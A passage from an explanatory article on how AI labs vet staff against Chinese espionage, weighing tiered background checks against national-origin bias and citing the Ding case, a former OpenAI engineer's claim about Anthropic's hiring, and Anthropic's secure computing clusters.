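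Conduct also gives a lab more grounds for action than birthplace does. Ding's birthplace was no secret when Google hired him, and it did not distinguish him from thousands of honest colleagues. His second job as chief technology officer of a Beijing start-up and his upload of 129 files in a day set him apart.

Just Security proposes matching the depth of vetting to the harm an employee could do. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and government watchlists. Those who use unreleased models or run weapons tests would also answer questions about travel, foreign contacts and business ties, and the few who can move model weights would face the closest scrutiny. Chinese-born employees would still bear more of this burden, because more of them have family in China. The system is fairer than a ban only if reviewers can distinguish ordinary family contact, such as a weekly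 call to a parent, from signs of risk, such as an undisclosed salary.

### What the labs have done

Google and OpenAI had tightened staff screening by June 2024 amid fears of Chinese espionage, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Euro2day's *Σκανάρει υπαλλήλους η Silicon Valley, φόβοι για κατασκοπεία από Κίνα*. OpenAI had tightened its vetting further by mid-2025. No major lab has announced a policy of rejecting Chinese applicants, and such a policy would probably be illegal.

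An unannounced preference would be harder to detect. In autumn 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI engineer, said on a podcast that Anthropic does not like hiring Chinese people and that OpenAI employs considerably more of them. VietTimes' *Cựu kỹ sư OpenAI cáo buộc Anthropic* reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. DePue was describing a competitor of his former employer, and a Chinese technology site had recently reported that several graduates of a university in Wuhan joined Anthropic that year, though a few hires don't rule out a bias. Figures on applicants and job offers by national origin would be better evidence, but neither company has published any.

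Anthropic has lost at least one Chinese researcher partly because of its public position on China. In September 2025 the company extended its ban on Chinese customers to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and described China as an adversary. Yao Shunyu, who had helped develop Claude 3.7 Sonnet, moved to Google DeepMind that year and gave Anthropic's "anti-China" statements as one of his reasons.

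On the day DePue's interview came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced new protections for the company's secrets. Anthropic had begun requiring staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computer clusters with strict access controls, and it planned to move research into similarly secure environments. As VietTimes describes them, these measures restrict employees' access regardless of birthplace.
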